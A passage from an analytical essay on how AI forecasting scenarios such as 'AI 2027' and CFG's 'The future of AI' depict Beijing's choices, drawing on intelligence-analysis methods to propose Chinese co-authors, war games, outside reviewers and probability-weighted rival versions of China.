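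According to the study, self-censorship was the likely reason for most of the cuts. The Party loses power in a coup in the scenario, yet the scenario's website was accessible in China without special software. The study suggests that systematic blocking of such forecasts could be a sign that Beijing had begun to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. The lack of blocking is only weak evidence that it had not, since the censors may have ignored something that few people were reading.

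The cuts removed the passages that a Chinese reader would be best placed to correct. Few people in China could safely publish an article explaining why a General Secretary would never offer such concessions, so scenario authors who want that advice will mostly have to get it in private.

### How much can a scenario leave out?

A story can follow only a few paths, but even if each of the five assumptions in the table had only two possible outcomes, there would be 32 versions of Beijing. Dean therefore advises authors who don't know China well to concentrate on its leadership. Kent similarly thought that an estimate listing everything Moscow might do was of little use to planners. Smith replies that since the mid-1990s, senior American officials have increasingly asked analysts for several plausible outcomes, including unlikely but important ones.

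More detail would not necessarily make a scenario more accurate either. Heuer describes an experiment in which horse-racing experts predicted the results of 40 past races, using five, ten, 20 and then 40 pieces of information about each horse. On average their predictions got no better, but the experts became steadily more confident. A scenario with ten Chinese ministries might likewise be more convincing without being more accurate. The precise chip counts in *AI 2027* may already have this effect on readers.

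Simplifying does the most harm when it changes a scenario's ending. Much of the plot of *AI 2027* depends on the assumption that China has a national project. In August 2027 of the scenario, DeepCent has three-quarters of China's AI compute, or 7.5 percent of the world's, while OpenBrain has 20 percent. If seven Chinese companies shared that 7.5 percent equally, each would have about 1 percent, and OpenBrain would have about 19 times as much compute as its nearest Chinese rival, rather than less than three times as much. DeepCent would then be unlikely to stay two months behind, and Americans would have a weaker case for racing on.

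Aschenbrenner defends his view by arguing that prudent planners should prepare for an all-out Chinese effort. Kent understood that worst-case estimates are attractive because nobody can accuse their author of complacency. But he warned that readers either stop listening or the estimates frighten them into "a drastically wrong policy decision".

Another defence is to state the assumptions openly. CFG's *The future of AI* lists those behind each of its five scenarios and gives each scenario two endings. That openness makes a thin portrait of Beijing easier to forgive, but the portrait can still mislead. In one ending, after a wave of automated hacking, China, the United States and the European Union hastily ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. CFG hardly explains why China would agree. China's draft export controls of October 2026 use the same threshold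 but leave companies largely free to publish.

### Ways to build a better Beijing

Chinese co-authors would improve the scenarios, but they would face risks. A scholar in Shanghai could hardly put her name to a story that ends with the Party's overthrow. She might be able to write about how ministries would respond to an American offer and leave the endings to others. Authors who have left China could write more freely but may know less about the current leadership. Kent's former Communists are a warning that people can share a country or an ideology with rulers and still misjudge them.

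Chinese players in war games would have the same limitations, though taking part in a private game would be less demanding than signing an article. Retired officials and scholars who already attend unofficial talks with Americans could play Beijing in some games, and Western specialists on China could play it in others. If the two groups made different choices, the organisers would know which of their assumptions to examine first.

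Scenario authors could also seek criticism from people who don't share their expectations about AI. Heuer describes a CIA office that had analysts from other branches review each report, because an author's close colleagues were the least likely to question its basic assumptions. Suitable reviewers for a scenario might be experts on Chinese industrial policy who doubt that superintelligence is near.

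Heuer also recommends keeping a record of surprises. He cites a study of five surprise attacks in which analysts kept their broad assumptions every time, no matter how many reports contradicted them. For *AI 2027*, the record for 2026 would include Beijing's refusal of American chips and its mild draft export controls. These don't disprove the whole scenario, but they fit better with a government that wants AI for its industry and expects to have time.

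Authors could go further and write rival versions of Beijing, with a probability for each. The figures below are invented to show the method:

| Version of Beijing | Probability that it is right | Chance that it accepts Plan A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to lose a race to superintelligence | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Wants AI mainly for industry | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Expects to catch up | 20% | 10% | 2% |

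The contributions add up to a 34 percent chance of acceptance. A reader who assigns 60 percent to the industrial version and 20 percent to the losing version would get 26 percent. People with different estimates could then argue about the evidence for each version, such as chip purchases and budgets, instead of about whether the story feels realistic.
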